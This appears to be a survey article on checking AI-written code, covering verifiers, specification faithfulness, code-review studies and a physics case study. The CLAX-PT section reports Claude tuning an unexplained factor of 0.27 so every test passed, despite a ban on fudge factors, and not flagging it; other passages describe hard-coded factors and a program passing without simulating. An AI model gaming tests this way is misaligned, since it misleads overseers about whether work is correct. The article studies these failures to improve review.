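| DirichletBC | A surface stays at a given temperature |
| ConvectiveHeatFluxBC | A surface exchanges heat with the air |
| Nothing listed for a surface | No heat crosses that surface |

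If an agent omits the description of the outer surface, MOOSE can still run the simulation, but it treats the wall as perfectly insulated on the outside. If the agent omits heat storage, the simulated wall responds instantly to changes in the weather. Both results may look plausible.

Song and colleagues built MooseBench, a set of 220 simulation requests in ordinary scientific language, each with an input file written by an expert. They also built a verifier that compares two input files without running a simulation or using an AI model as a judge. It looks up each part of a file in a table that gives the corresponding equation term, finds the coefficients and material properties, and records the boundary and initial conditions. It then puts both sets of equations into a standard form, for instance by adding together a term that one file has split in two. Finally, it pairs the items from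 the two files and checks that they match, requiring numbers to agree to within one part in a million.

Each check ends as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If a file contains a part that the table doesn't cover, the verifier reports that part as unresolved and never accepts the file.

The researchers tested the verifier by altering the experts' files. It accepted all 962 harmless rewrites, such as renaming a variable or reordering the parts. A simpler tool that compared the names and numbers directly would have raised false alarms on 742 of them. The verifier also flagged 1,286 of 1,313 changes to the physics, such as a missing term or a reversed sign. It accepted none of the other 27. It marked 9 as unresolved, and the remaining 18 left no equation to reconstruct. When the researchers ran some of the altered files, none of the 77 harmless rewrites changed the solution, while 75 of the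 80 comparable changes to the physics did.

They then used the verifier on files written by AI models. Three models first wrote files from the request alone. In a later experiment, OpenAI models also wrote out the equations and conditions they intended to use:

| Model | Wrote a specification too? | Runnable files, out of 220 | Runnable files with a violation | Runnable files that passed every check |
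|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 145 | 59 (41%) | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 112 | 66 (59%) | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 91 | 55 (60%) | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 132 | 75 (57%) | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Yes | 78 | 52 (67%) | 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 110 | 73 (66%) | 29 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | 143 | 97 (68%) | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | 133 | 40 (30%) | 75 |

The remaining runnable files had only unresolved checks, so it is unclear whether they were right. Of the first three models' files that ran to completion, 39–56% solved a different problem from the expert's. Two small Qwen models from 2025 produced only 17 runnable files between them.

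The table shows that running without errors is poor evidence that a simulation is right, but it doesn't measure the best that current agents can do. Each model made only one attempt per request, and the OpenAI models ran with their reasoning effort set to "none". They might do much better with reasoning switched on.

Of the 180 runnable files with violations from the first three models, 173 had an error in the physics, most often in a coefficient or a boundary condition. The other seven differed only in the size of the region or the length of time simulated. The researchers solved a subset of the problems and compared the results with the experts' solutions. The median error among files with a violation was 193%, and 56 of 63 were off by more than 1%, compared with 6 of the 48 files that passed every check.

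The verifier doesn't check whether the simulation's grid is fine enough or whether the solver has converged, and it raises a false alarm if a correct file uses different units. It also depends on the experts' files being correct, and the researchers corrected 38 terms in 34 of the 220 files during the project.

### How a report can spread a misreading

Reviewers usually have no expert's file to compare with, so Song and colleagues tested a substitute. Each model wrote its own specification from the request, then an input file, and then had one chance to repair the file. In one version of the experiment, the model checked the file against the specification itself. In another, it received the verifier's report on the differences between the two. The researchers scored the files by comparing them with the expert's, with 1 as a perfect score:

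| Model | Score before repair | Change after a self-check | Change after the verifier's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.811 | +0.004 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.620 | +0.005 | −0.013 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.759 | +0.004 | −0.045 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.798 | +0.018 | +0.042 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.793 | +0.021 | +0.004 |

The verifier's report made the files worse for three of the five models, because the specification was sometimes wrong where the file was right. For example, a request might give the outdoor air temperature, and the model's specification might wrongly treat it as the temperature of the wall's surface. If the input file correctly has the surface exchanging heat with the air, the verifier reports a violation, and the model edits the file to match the mistaken specification. Errors introduced this way accounted for 28 of the 35 files that got worse for GPT-5.4 mini, and 30 of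 54 for GPT-5.4. They occurred in at most two files when those models checked their own work.

Running the repaired files would not have revealed the damage. For four of the five models, including all three that got worse, more files ran after the report than after the self-check.

To confirm the cause, the researchers corrected a third of the errors in the three models' specifications, then two thirds, then all of them. The report became more useful at each step, and once all the errors were corrected, it beat the self-check for all three models. With the expert's specification, the report beat the self-check for all four models tested, by 0.018 to 0.038. An automatic check is therefore worth adding to an agent's repair process once someone has confirmed the specification, but it can do harm before that.

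### How faithful AI-written specifications are

Wang and colleagues studied the same problem in formal specifications for C programs. They took 500 correct and 903 faulty programs, all written by people for programming contests. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro the written requirement and one program, without saying whether the program was correct. Each model then wrote a specification for Frama-C to check. If the specification is faithful to the requirement, the proof should fail for a faulty program.

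Only 24–26% of the faulty programs received a specification that Frama-C could read and that the researchers' tests classified as faithful. Frama-C could read far more of GPT-5.5's specifications than the other two models', but GPT-5.5 was barely more likely to write a faithful one. Many of its specifications were too complex for the researchers to classify, so its true rate of faithful specifications may be higher. The researchers also switched off the models' thinking modes.

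The most dangerous result is a successful proof of a faulty program. This happened with 185 of the 1,730 readable specifications, or about 11%:

| Model | Proofs that wrongly succeeded | Specification copied the program's error | Specification was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69 | 36 | 33 |

These two causes match the two flawed postconditions for the circle program. The automatic classification agreed only moderately with human judgement, so the split between the two causes is approximate. Adding requirements to a weak specification is fairly easy, but a specification that copies the program's error may look complete.

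The share of successful proofs is also a misleading way to compare methods, because the method with the highest share is the one most likely to copy an error from the code. On the correct programs, the models' specifications led to a successful proof 22.7% of the time when the models were given only the code, 18.5% when they were given the code and the requirement, and 9.3% when they were given the requirement and only the function's inputs and output type.

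Repeated feedback from Frama-C and an AI judge raised the share of faulty programs with a faithful specification from 25.0% to 29.5%. But GPT-5.5 did best after one round and then got worse, possibly because further changes made its specifications match the faulty code more closely.

Formal specifications may not currently be the best way for a model to check such programs. In a comparison on 557 of them, GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the faulty ones when it used HoarePrompt, a method that describes in ordinary language what is true at each step of the code. The best method based on formal specifications accepted only 33.2% of the correct programs, mostly because the proofs failed.

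Other studies found that models struggle to write complete specifications. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) tested 24 models on 40 tasks, and none wrote correct preconditions and postconditions for all of them. Postconditions were harder than preconditions.

In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models write specifications for the HumanEval programming problems. For each specification, a model tried to prove that the specification accepted known correct outputs, and then that it also accepted wrong outputs from programs with planted faults. The best of the six, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed both stages for 28.05% of the problems, and the worst did so for 1.22%.

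These low scores partly reflect how hard the proofs are. When Yang and colleagues tried the first stage on expert-written specifications, the best model completed the proofs for only 30.49% of problems. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has since become much better at proofs.

### Checking the specification with the user

A reviewer can check a specification by asking the user about concrete cases. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that has a model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. For a request to find the items shared by two lists, the user might have to decide whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers "no", TiCoder discards the candidates that keep repeats. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%.

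*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) applies the idea to formal specifications. Its tool, Monty, has a model write several formal versions of a sentence and discards those that don't match the sentence's meaning. It then keeps the most likely version that the code satisfies and the most likely version that the code violates, so it doesn't assume that the code is right. If both are plausible, it shows the user a case where they differ, such as inserting an empty value into a list. With a small model, Monty raised the share of its answers that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one set of tasks and from 64% to 85% on another. But a program that always chose correctly stood in for the user, and real users will sometimes choose wrongly.

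A tool can also show the user the whole specification in a notation close to ordinary language. *FlowCheck* (2026) does this for web applications, with a deliberately simple language for describing what users can see and do. Councilman and colleagues' tool, Astrogator, does it for Ansible, a language for setting up computers. The user confirms a short formal query, and Astrogator then tries to prove that the code satisfies it. On 21 tasks, it verified 83% of correct programs and identified 92% of incorrect ones.

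Checking code against a written specification saves the user from checking details of the code, such as the different name that the Python package numpy has on some versions of Linux. But a request can't cover what the user forgot to mention. For example, a request to create a file may not say who should be able to read it.

### Checking the specification with altered outputs

Reviewers can use planted faults to test a specification, just as they can to test a test suite. Lahiri describes a method that starts with known correct outputs, alters them and counts how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects. Researchers used this method to find that the "strong" specification for common items accepted an empty list. The method doesn't need a program, so a reviewer can use it before the agent writes any code.

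The four contracts for the circle program show how much depends on the examples. For the acute triangle (0,0), (6,0), (3,4), the right answer is 3.125, and 2.5 and 7,200 are two altered answers. For the obtuse triangle (0,0), (10,0), (5,1), the right answer is 5:

| Contract | 3.125 (right) | 2.5 (wrong) | 7,200 (wrong) | 5 for the obtuse triangle (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clauses | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
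| First clause only | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| The circle passes through all three points | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Both clauses, acute triangles only | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Not covered |

The altered outputs reveal the weak contract but not the one that repeats the program's false assumption. The contract with the false assumption gets a perfect score until somebody supplies the right answer for an obtuse triangle. The same example reveals the narrow precondition if the reviewer counts the valid inputs that the contract excludes.

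### Writing the specification twice

A reviewer can also ask a model for several formal specifications and have a solver check whether they are equivalent. However, models often repeat the same mistake, so the specifications can agree and still be wrong. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make this less likely by having a model write specifications in two languages with different structures.

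For each task, the model writes 10 specifications in ordinary logic. An algorithm then cuts these into pieces in two different ways and uses each set of pieces as the vocabulary of a new language, so that none of the 10 has the same structure in both languages. The model writes 10 specifications in each language. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

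Dai and colleagues tested the method on HumanEval+, an expanded version of HumanEval, and on harder problems from LiveCodeBench, using GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash:

| | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with an accepted specification | 29.8% | 8.8% |
| Accepted specifications that were right, by model setting | 52–81% | 50–69% |
| Faulty programs rejected by accepted specifications that allowed the correct outputs | 98.6% | 96.2% |
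| The same figure for the best simpler method | 92.8% | 78.3% |

A specification counted as right if it accepted the correct outputs, allowing for some checks that timed out, and rejected every faulty program tested. Voting among 30 specifications in a single language accepted a specification for 73.3% of the HumanEval+ problems. But the models' initial attempts included a right one for only 39.2%, so voting must have accepted many wrong specifications.

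Writing specifications in two languages instead of one reduced shared errors but did not eliminate them. On HumanEval+, when two specifications in different languages were both wrong, they were wrong in exactly the same way 21.9% of the time, compared with 25.2% for pairs in a single language. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. The specifications in both languages come from the same initial specifications, so a mistake that appears in all the initial ones can easily survive.

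Disagreement between specifications can reveal a decision the user needs to make. One problem asked whether a word, or any version of it with letters moved from one end to the other, appears inside another word. It didn't say what to do if the word to search for is empty. In one language, 8 of the 10 specifications required the answer "no" for an empty word, while all 10 in the other required "yes". Each set looked consistent alone, so the omission became clear only when the two were compared.

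### Rebuilding the program from the specification

*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) tests whether a specification is detailed enough by having a second agent rebuild the program from it. A model first writes the specification in ordinary language, based on the code and the developer's conversation with the coding agent. The second agent sees neither the code nor the conversation. The researchers score the rebuilt program from 0 to 6, using tests, a list of required behaviours and an AI model's overall judgement.

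The average score on 72 internal company projects rose from 5.06 to 5.74 after the model improved the specifications. In one example, a developer's own summary led to a program that scored 0.5, partly because it didn't distinguish failing to read a record from failing to delete one.

The specifications were also much shorter than the code, which makes them easier for people to review. But a high score means only that the specification describes the original program well. If the specification required "the radius of the circle through all three points", a second agent would rebuild the faulty circle program.

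The other methods can miss this error too. If every candidate specification requires the circle to pass through all three points, a solver will prove them equivalent, and a tool that shows the user only disagreements will show nothing. Showing the user a few varied cases is therefore worthwhile even when all the candidates agree. Someone who sees the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1) drawn on a circle of radius 13 can tell that a much smaller circle would enclose them.

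## Having experts review the code and its results

A circle drawn far too large for its three points is easy to spot, but most errors take a reviewer with particular knowledge to find. A software reviewer knows what the functions in the codebase do, which other code relies on them and how the team prefers to write things. A domain expert knows the subject, such as building physics or a shop's returns policy, but may not read code.

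A programmer who reviews the shop's refund code can confirm that it correctly counts the days since the order. The returns manager knows that the shop counts from delivery, but will notice the mistake only if someone explains the program's rule or shows the manager its result for a customer whose parcel came late.

### What to show each reviewer

| Material | Reviewer | An error it could reveal |
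|---|---|---|
| The changed code and the code that calls it | Software reviewer | A patch that breaks another feature |
| A list of constants with their units and sources | Both | A number that nobody can explain |
| Formulas and rules, written the way the field writes them | Domain expert | "Days since the order" in the refund program |
| A plot over the full range of inputs | Domain expert | A heat loss that grows without limit as the wall gets thinner |
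| Drawings or worked records of single cases | Domain expert | A circle much larger than its three points need |
| The most surprising outputs | Domain expert | A refusal for a customer whose parcel arrived late |

An expert may have time to review only a few dozen results, so the selection matters. A useful selection includes extreme cases, cases close to a limit in the rules, outputs that surprised somebody, and a few ordinary cases picked at random. Asking the expert for a rough prediction before showing each result also helps, because people can usually explain a number once they have seen it. In spectroxide, Claude had a physical explanation for two of the errors that the physicists later found.

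Many researchers who use AI to write code do less than this. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted about 500 researchers' descriptions of how they check such code. Just over half (52.8%) mentioned running it to see whether it worked, 22.5% inspecting the output, 19.4% reading the code and 16.2% looking at a plot. Only 11.1% mentioned using their own intuition or knowledge of the subject, and 8.9% mentioned consulting documentation, published work or reference code. They may do checks they didn't mention, but the one they mentioned most, running the code, is the least likely to expose a misunderstanding of the domain.

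*How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) reports from interviews that some scientists read AI-written code line by line, while others looked for familiar features, such as a loop over the right items. Several relied on the model's own explanation, which may contain the same mistake as the code.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how software reviewers judge patches that pass their tests. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

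The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had accepted all of them. METR used this figure to account for variation in such decisions, dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68%. A model with acceptable patches for 34% of the problems would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the share of problems for which the models' patches passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, even after allowing for the variation in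 their decisions.

The maintainers rejected half of the patches, but not always because the code calculated something wrong. They gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons concern what the program does. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. On many problems where earlier patches had failed the tests, Claude 4 Opus's patches passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality. The studies that compared agents' patches with developers' patches counted only wrong behaviour, and put its share at about 11% and 20%.

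METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainers thought it was at least 80% of the way to one they would merge. This more lenient standard gave very similar results, so missing finishing touches do not explain the gap.

The study has several limits. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work, so METR does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The problems were small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average. The maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old patches. The newest models date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. METR found some evidence that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to a very uncertain 4.1 points when METR included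 only the best model of each period. This evidence is too weak to estimate the gap for current agents.

METR suggested that the gap might help explain its earlier finding that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers in early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up, although the trial had become unreliable by then, partly because some developers declined to take part.

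### CLAX-PT and the factor of 0.27

Unlike the maintainers, who were judging changes to software that already worked, Nguyen, a physicist on the CLAX-PT project, had to judge a whole new program while Claude Code was writing it. The work took 57 sessions over 12 working days and produced about 2,100 lines of code. The program calculates nine curves that describe how galaxies cluster, and Claude tested each against the established program CLASS-PT. After 24 sessions, the three curves for clustering in real space agreed with CLASS-PT to within 1%. The other six, which describe clustering as it appears through telescopes, had errors of 8% to 86%.

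Astronomers work out how far away a galaxy is from the stretching of its light, which also depends on how fast the galaxy is moving towards or away from them. Clustering therefore looks different along the line of sight than across it. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred spacing between galaxies, and large-scale movements of matter have since blurred it. As telescopes see it, the amount of blurring also depends on direction:

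Σ²(μ) = (1 + f(2 + f)μ²)σ_v² + f²μ²(μ² − 1)σ_BAO²

Here μ is the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, f measures how fast cosmic structure is growing, and the two σ² terms do not depend on direction. The formula gives σ_v² across the line of sight, where μ is 0, and (1 + f)²σ_v² along it, where μ is 1. If f is 0.7, the second value is 2.89 times the first.

Claude had written the program to use the same amount of blurring in all directions. The program calculated each curve from fixed tables of coefficients, and no choice of coefficients could reproduce the way the blurring changes with angle. Claude spent the next 33 sessions adjusting them anyway. It added terms, changed the method of integration and compared individual numbers with the reference. Each change improved one curve and made another worse.

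Without mentioning any physics, Nguyen asked Claude to consider whether the program's structure was wrong. Claude defended its design and went back to the coefficients. It reconsidered only when Nguyen pointed out that the blurring depends on direction. Claude had noticed in its first sessions that CLASS-PT contains two versions of the calculation, and had copied the simpler one. It now used the other version to rewrite the program in a single session, calculating the clustering at a series of angles and then combining the results. The errors fell to about 2% or less, and four of the six curves passed immediately.

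To correct the remaining two, Claude multiplied one term in an existing formula by a new number, α. It tried values between 0 and 1 and found that 0.27 brought all nine curves within 1% of the reference. Every test passed, and Claude saved the change as finished. Nguyen had banned "fudge factors" in the written instructions from the start, but Claude treated α as a free parameter of the formula and didn't report it as a violation.

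Nguyen asked what α stood for in the theory, or whether Claude had copied it from CLASS-PT. Claude confirmed that α had no derivation and did not appear in CLASS-PT. When α was set to 0, errors in the real-space curves rose above 1%, which suggested that α was compensating for a fault elsewhere. An early step of the calculation still used the same blurring in every direction. After a three-line correction, all nine curves passed without any tuned number, and α was dropped 50 minutes after it was introduced.

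Nguyen expects that the program would have given wrong predictions for a universe with different properties, because Claude had chosen 0.27 to fit one set of properties. The project's tests already covered other sets, but they did not expose the factor.

This is one project with one physicist and models from early 2026, so a newer agent might find the direction-dependent blurring without help. The session transcripts were deleted, so the account of who proposed each correction rests partly on Nguyen's memory. Nguyen stepped in only when Claude was stuck, so there was little chance to see an expert's hunch turn out wrong. The project also didn't test whether pointing Claude to the other version in CLASS-PT, without explaining the physics, would have worked.

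### A review procedure based on the case

A reviewer can apply the same questions to the heat-loss program from the comparison with a reference. That program leaves out the resistance of the air on the wall's two surfaces (0.17) and multiplies its result by 0.9363 to pass its only test.

The reviewer starts by asking what each constant stands for, in what unit, and where it comes from. An agent might answer that 0.9363 is a "calibration factor", which only restates the problem. A heating engineer could work out that it equals 2.5/(2.5 + 0.17), the wall's share of the total resistance. The wall in the test has a resistance of 2.5, but other walls need other factors:

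| Wall's resistance | Factor that gives the right answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.746 |
| 2.5 | 0.936 |
| 5.0 | 0.967 |

The number is therefore a result for one wall, which the agent hard-coded into the program. Reviewers can ask the same question about business rules. For example, the 37 days in the rejected refund patch appear in no clause of the returns policy.

Next, the reviewer switches off each tuned number by setting a multiplier to 1 or an added term to 0, and runs the tests again. Without the factor, the program returns 8.00 watts instead of 7.49, so the program is missing something that reduces the heat loss by 6%. This step shows the expert which results the number affects and by how much. It does not prove that the number is illegitimate, since removing a real physical quantity would change the results too. Nguyen recommends running this check automatically before the agent can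 save any change that introduces a tuned number.

The program also has to give correct results for inputs other than those the agent adjusted it to match. For the wall, testing this means changing the resistance, because changing the temperature leaves the error hidden. An expert can help choose which input to vary by identifying those that affect the missing part of the calculation.

Before looking at more output, the expert and the agent should each write down a result that would show the model to be wrong. For heat loss, the engineer might write down any value above the limit for a very thin wall, which is about 118 watts per square metre at a temperature difference of 20 degrees. The program exceeds this limit. If the agent can suggest only that the existing tests might fail, the reviewer still has no independent way to check the model.

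The team needs a rule for when to call the expert. Nguyen suggests calling after about 5 to 10 sessions without steady improvement, which would have brought in a physicist at around session 30 instead of session 56. The agent should give the expert a record of what each attempt improved and what it made worse. In CLAX-PT, the pattern of gains and losses was better evidence of a wrong structure than any single failed test. The expert's reply should include a fact about the subject, since a general request to think again achieved nothing.

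### The argument that agents have replaced human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) argues that human review of ordinary code changes is no longer worthwhile. The paper draws on earlier studies and contains no new experiment. It estimates that developers at large companies spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and argues that agents can now find defects, enforce conventions and explain changes to the team at lower cost. Monperrus considers combining AI authors with human reviewers a dead end, because people approve AI-written code when it looks right and the tests pass, so their approval gives little assurance, and because the review queue grows as agents write faster.

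Some evidence from practice supports the second half of that argument. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-written patches in their GitHub data received no review, and that agents did most of the reviewing that took place.

Monperrus would still have people review high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The last exception covers many errors of understanding. The rule that the shop's 30 days start on delivery was such a requirement until the returns manager wrote it down. To reduce missed errors, Monperrus proposes that several agents review each change and have to agree. But in the launch-program experiment, described in a paper Monperrus co-wrote the same month, agents from several vendors made the same mistake about circles. Those agents were writing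 code and might do better as reviewers, but their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right on a question like that.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of how well agents review code in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught the bug before the change was merged in half of the cases, and it had got past review in the rest. The agents reviewed each change as it stood at the time and ranked their findings by importance. A review counted as a success if the known bug was among the top five findings.

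| | Bugs that human reviewers caught | Bugs that got past human review | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Either | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The table shows that agents and people each find many bugs that the other misses. It can't show that agents review better than people, because the human figures follow from how the researchers chose the bugs. The agent took about 10 minutes and cost $2.97 per change. Agents are improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, found 47.7%. The study did not count false alarms.

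The agents did worse where they needed more knowledge of the project. On 800 changes from two private codebases at one company, their scores were up to 25.5% lower. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private codebases were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other code, the project or what happens when the program runs.

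Across the leading models, review agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Some agents believed what the code's author had written. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the description both stated what the code was meant to do. Comments based on a misunderstanding of the domain could mislead a review agent in the same way.

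The agents spent only 8% of their steps running code. One exception was Claude Opus 5's review of a change to yt-dlp, a video downloader. It fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on them and found that the code could identify the video on only two of the nine livestream pages tested. A team can encourage this use of outside evidence by giving a review agent the policy or reference data and telling it to check the author's comments against them.

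*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments on how well AI reviewers find bugs without such sources. Each used five short Python functions with one planted bug apiece. The first set contained textbook bugs that models have seen many times in training, such as a missing leap-year rule for centuries. In later sets, the bugs broke conventions of particular fields. AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of these, depending on how obscure the convention was, and a panel of four models from three families had the same range. Five functions are too few for a reliable detection rate, but the reason for the failures is general. A function can be well written and logical, and contain nothing to suggest that it breaks an unstated convention.

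In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI agents suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. In a sample of 383 rejected AI suggestions, 28.7% were incorrect. Others were unnecessary, or the developer had solved the problem differently, so a rejected suggestion may still have pointed to a real fault.

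Over 95% of the agents' comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect. When people reviewed other people's code, 31% of their comments were questions meant to help them understand it, such as why the author had removed something. Nguyen's question about α is of this type. Such questions made up only 17% of people's comments on agents' code.

### Experiments on reviewers with and without AI help

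If people and agents find different errors, a reviewer with AI help should find more than either alone. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 experienced developers, who did 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. The researchers asked each developer to review three different programs: one without help, one starting from a review written by GPT-4, and one starting from a list of every planted problem, presented to them as an AI's work.

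| | Alone | With GPT-4's review | With a complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually all |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines that all the reviews together covered | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had searched as effectively with GPT-4's review as they did alone, and their misses had been independent of GPT-4's, they would have reported about 71%. Instead, they mostly commented on the places GPT-4 had pointed out and added little about the rest of the program. The differences in time and confidence were too small to be statistically reliable, and there was no sign that GPT-4's reviews saved time.

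Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers finish their own review before they look at the AI's, although they did not test that order. Current agents find far more bugs than GPT-4 did, so reviewers who follow them would miss fewer ordinary bugs. The risk of missing domain errors is greater, because an agent's comments may draw an expert's attention away from the formula to loops and error handling. The experiment could not measure this because the researchers deliberately chose programs that any experienced developer could understand.

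An OpenAI study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), had a more encouraging result. The researchers trained models to criticise AI-written code, and these critics caught more bugs than people OpenAI paid to review code. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer that did not exist.

AI help can also add to the reviewer's work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials of an AI that turned reviewers' comments into suggested patches. Reviewers who could see the patches spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, because they felt responsible for also checking the AI's code. The effect disappeared when the team collapsed the patches for reviewers but kept them visible to the code's authors.

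People may also spend longer on code without reviewing it more thoroughly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at complex code when it had that label, but their eyes moved across it in the same way, which suggests that they did not examine it in finer detail. The researchers did not measure how many faults participants found. The labels included a request that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it as background or as a requirement to check the code against. Showing reviewers the original request is easy and can reveal assumptions in the code that the request does not support.

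Reviewers at large companies have limited attention too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at one software company. Reviewers there are focusing more on design and intent, but they also have more and larger changes to review, some from authors who take too little responsibility for them. Those who used AI for reviewing did not find it easier to keep up with the volume.

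AI reviewers help domain experts most by checking things the experts would not otherwise check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of published research papers. Several were impressed that the AI had examined the papers' code and found possible errors. One said that a human reviewer would not have done so, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were wrong. Another checked the AI's findings with Claude Code, a second AI. An expert who doesn't read code can instead ask which published number would change if the finding were correct, have someone recalculate it, and judge whether the new value makes sense.

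## Combining the checks and deciding whether to accept the code

A reviewer seldom has the time or materials for every check. Auditing the tests and listing the assumptions require only the code, its history and a few outside sources, so they are worth doing for any program that matters. For further checks, a trusted reference is usually the best place to start, because it supplies answers for as many inputs as the reviewer likes. Without one, the reviewer can turn known laws and limits into properties and metamorphic relations, or test each clause of a written policy. If the only resource is an hour with an expert, the expert should spend it on the assumptions and a few surprising results.

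| Check | Error it is best at exposing | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test audit | Expected answers copied from the program | The tests and their history | The tests omit a case that nobody thinks of |
| List of assumptions | A false belief that someone can state | An outside source for each | The harmful assumption never reaches the list |
| Properties | An impossible output | A law or limit | The wrong answer is within the limit |
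| Metamorphic relations | A wrong response to a change | Knowledge of how the output should change | The error affects every output alike |
| Reference comparison | A wrong output on any shared input | A trusted program or published results | The agent copied the reference's mistake |
| Independent versions | An error that only some versions contain | Several accurate models | Every version rests on the same false belief |
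| Written specification | A departure from a stated rule | A specification that the user has confirmed | The specification contains the same misreading |
| Expert review | A broken rule that nobody wrote down | An expert and well-chosen cases | The expert never sees the case that matters |

Known answers are also weaker evidence if the agent can read them. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a fluid-flow task in which a 134-line program got full marks without simulating anything. The specification included formulas for the exact solutions, and the program evaluated them. The three strongest models wrote real simulations, but this couldn't be determined from their scores.

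### How much a second check adds

Suppose 1,000 programs pass their tests and 300 of them are wrong. A check that catches 60% of the wrong programs, with no false alarms, rejects 180 and accepts the other 120 along with the 700 correct ones. So 14.6% of the programs it accepts are wrong. The general formula for this share is

wm / (wm + (1 − w)(1 − f))

where w is the share of programs that were wrong before the check, m is the share of wrong programs that the check misses, and f is the share of correct programs that it rejects. In the example, w is 0.3, m is 0.4 and f is 0.

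A second check that also catches 60% may help a great deal or not at all:

| Second check | Wrong programs left | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Catches the same errors as the first | 120 | 14.6% |
| Repeats the first with new random inputs | 75 | 9.7% |
| Misses errors independently of the first | 48 | 6.4% |
| Is strong where the first is weak | 21 | 2.9% |

The second and fourth rows assume that the first check misses 10% of one half of the errors and 70% of the other half, or 40% overall. If the reviewer repeats the same check, 1% of the easier half and 49% of the harder half get past both runs, or 25% overall. If the second check instead has the opposite strengths, only 7% of each half gets past both.

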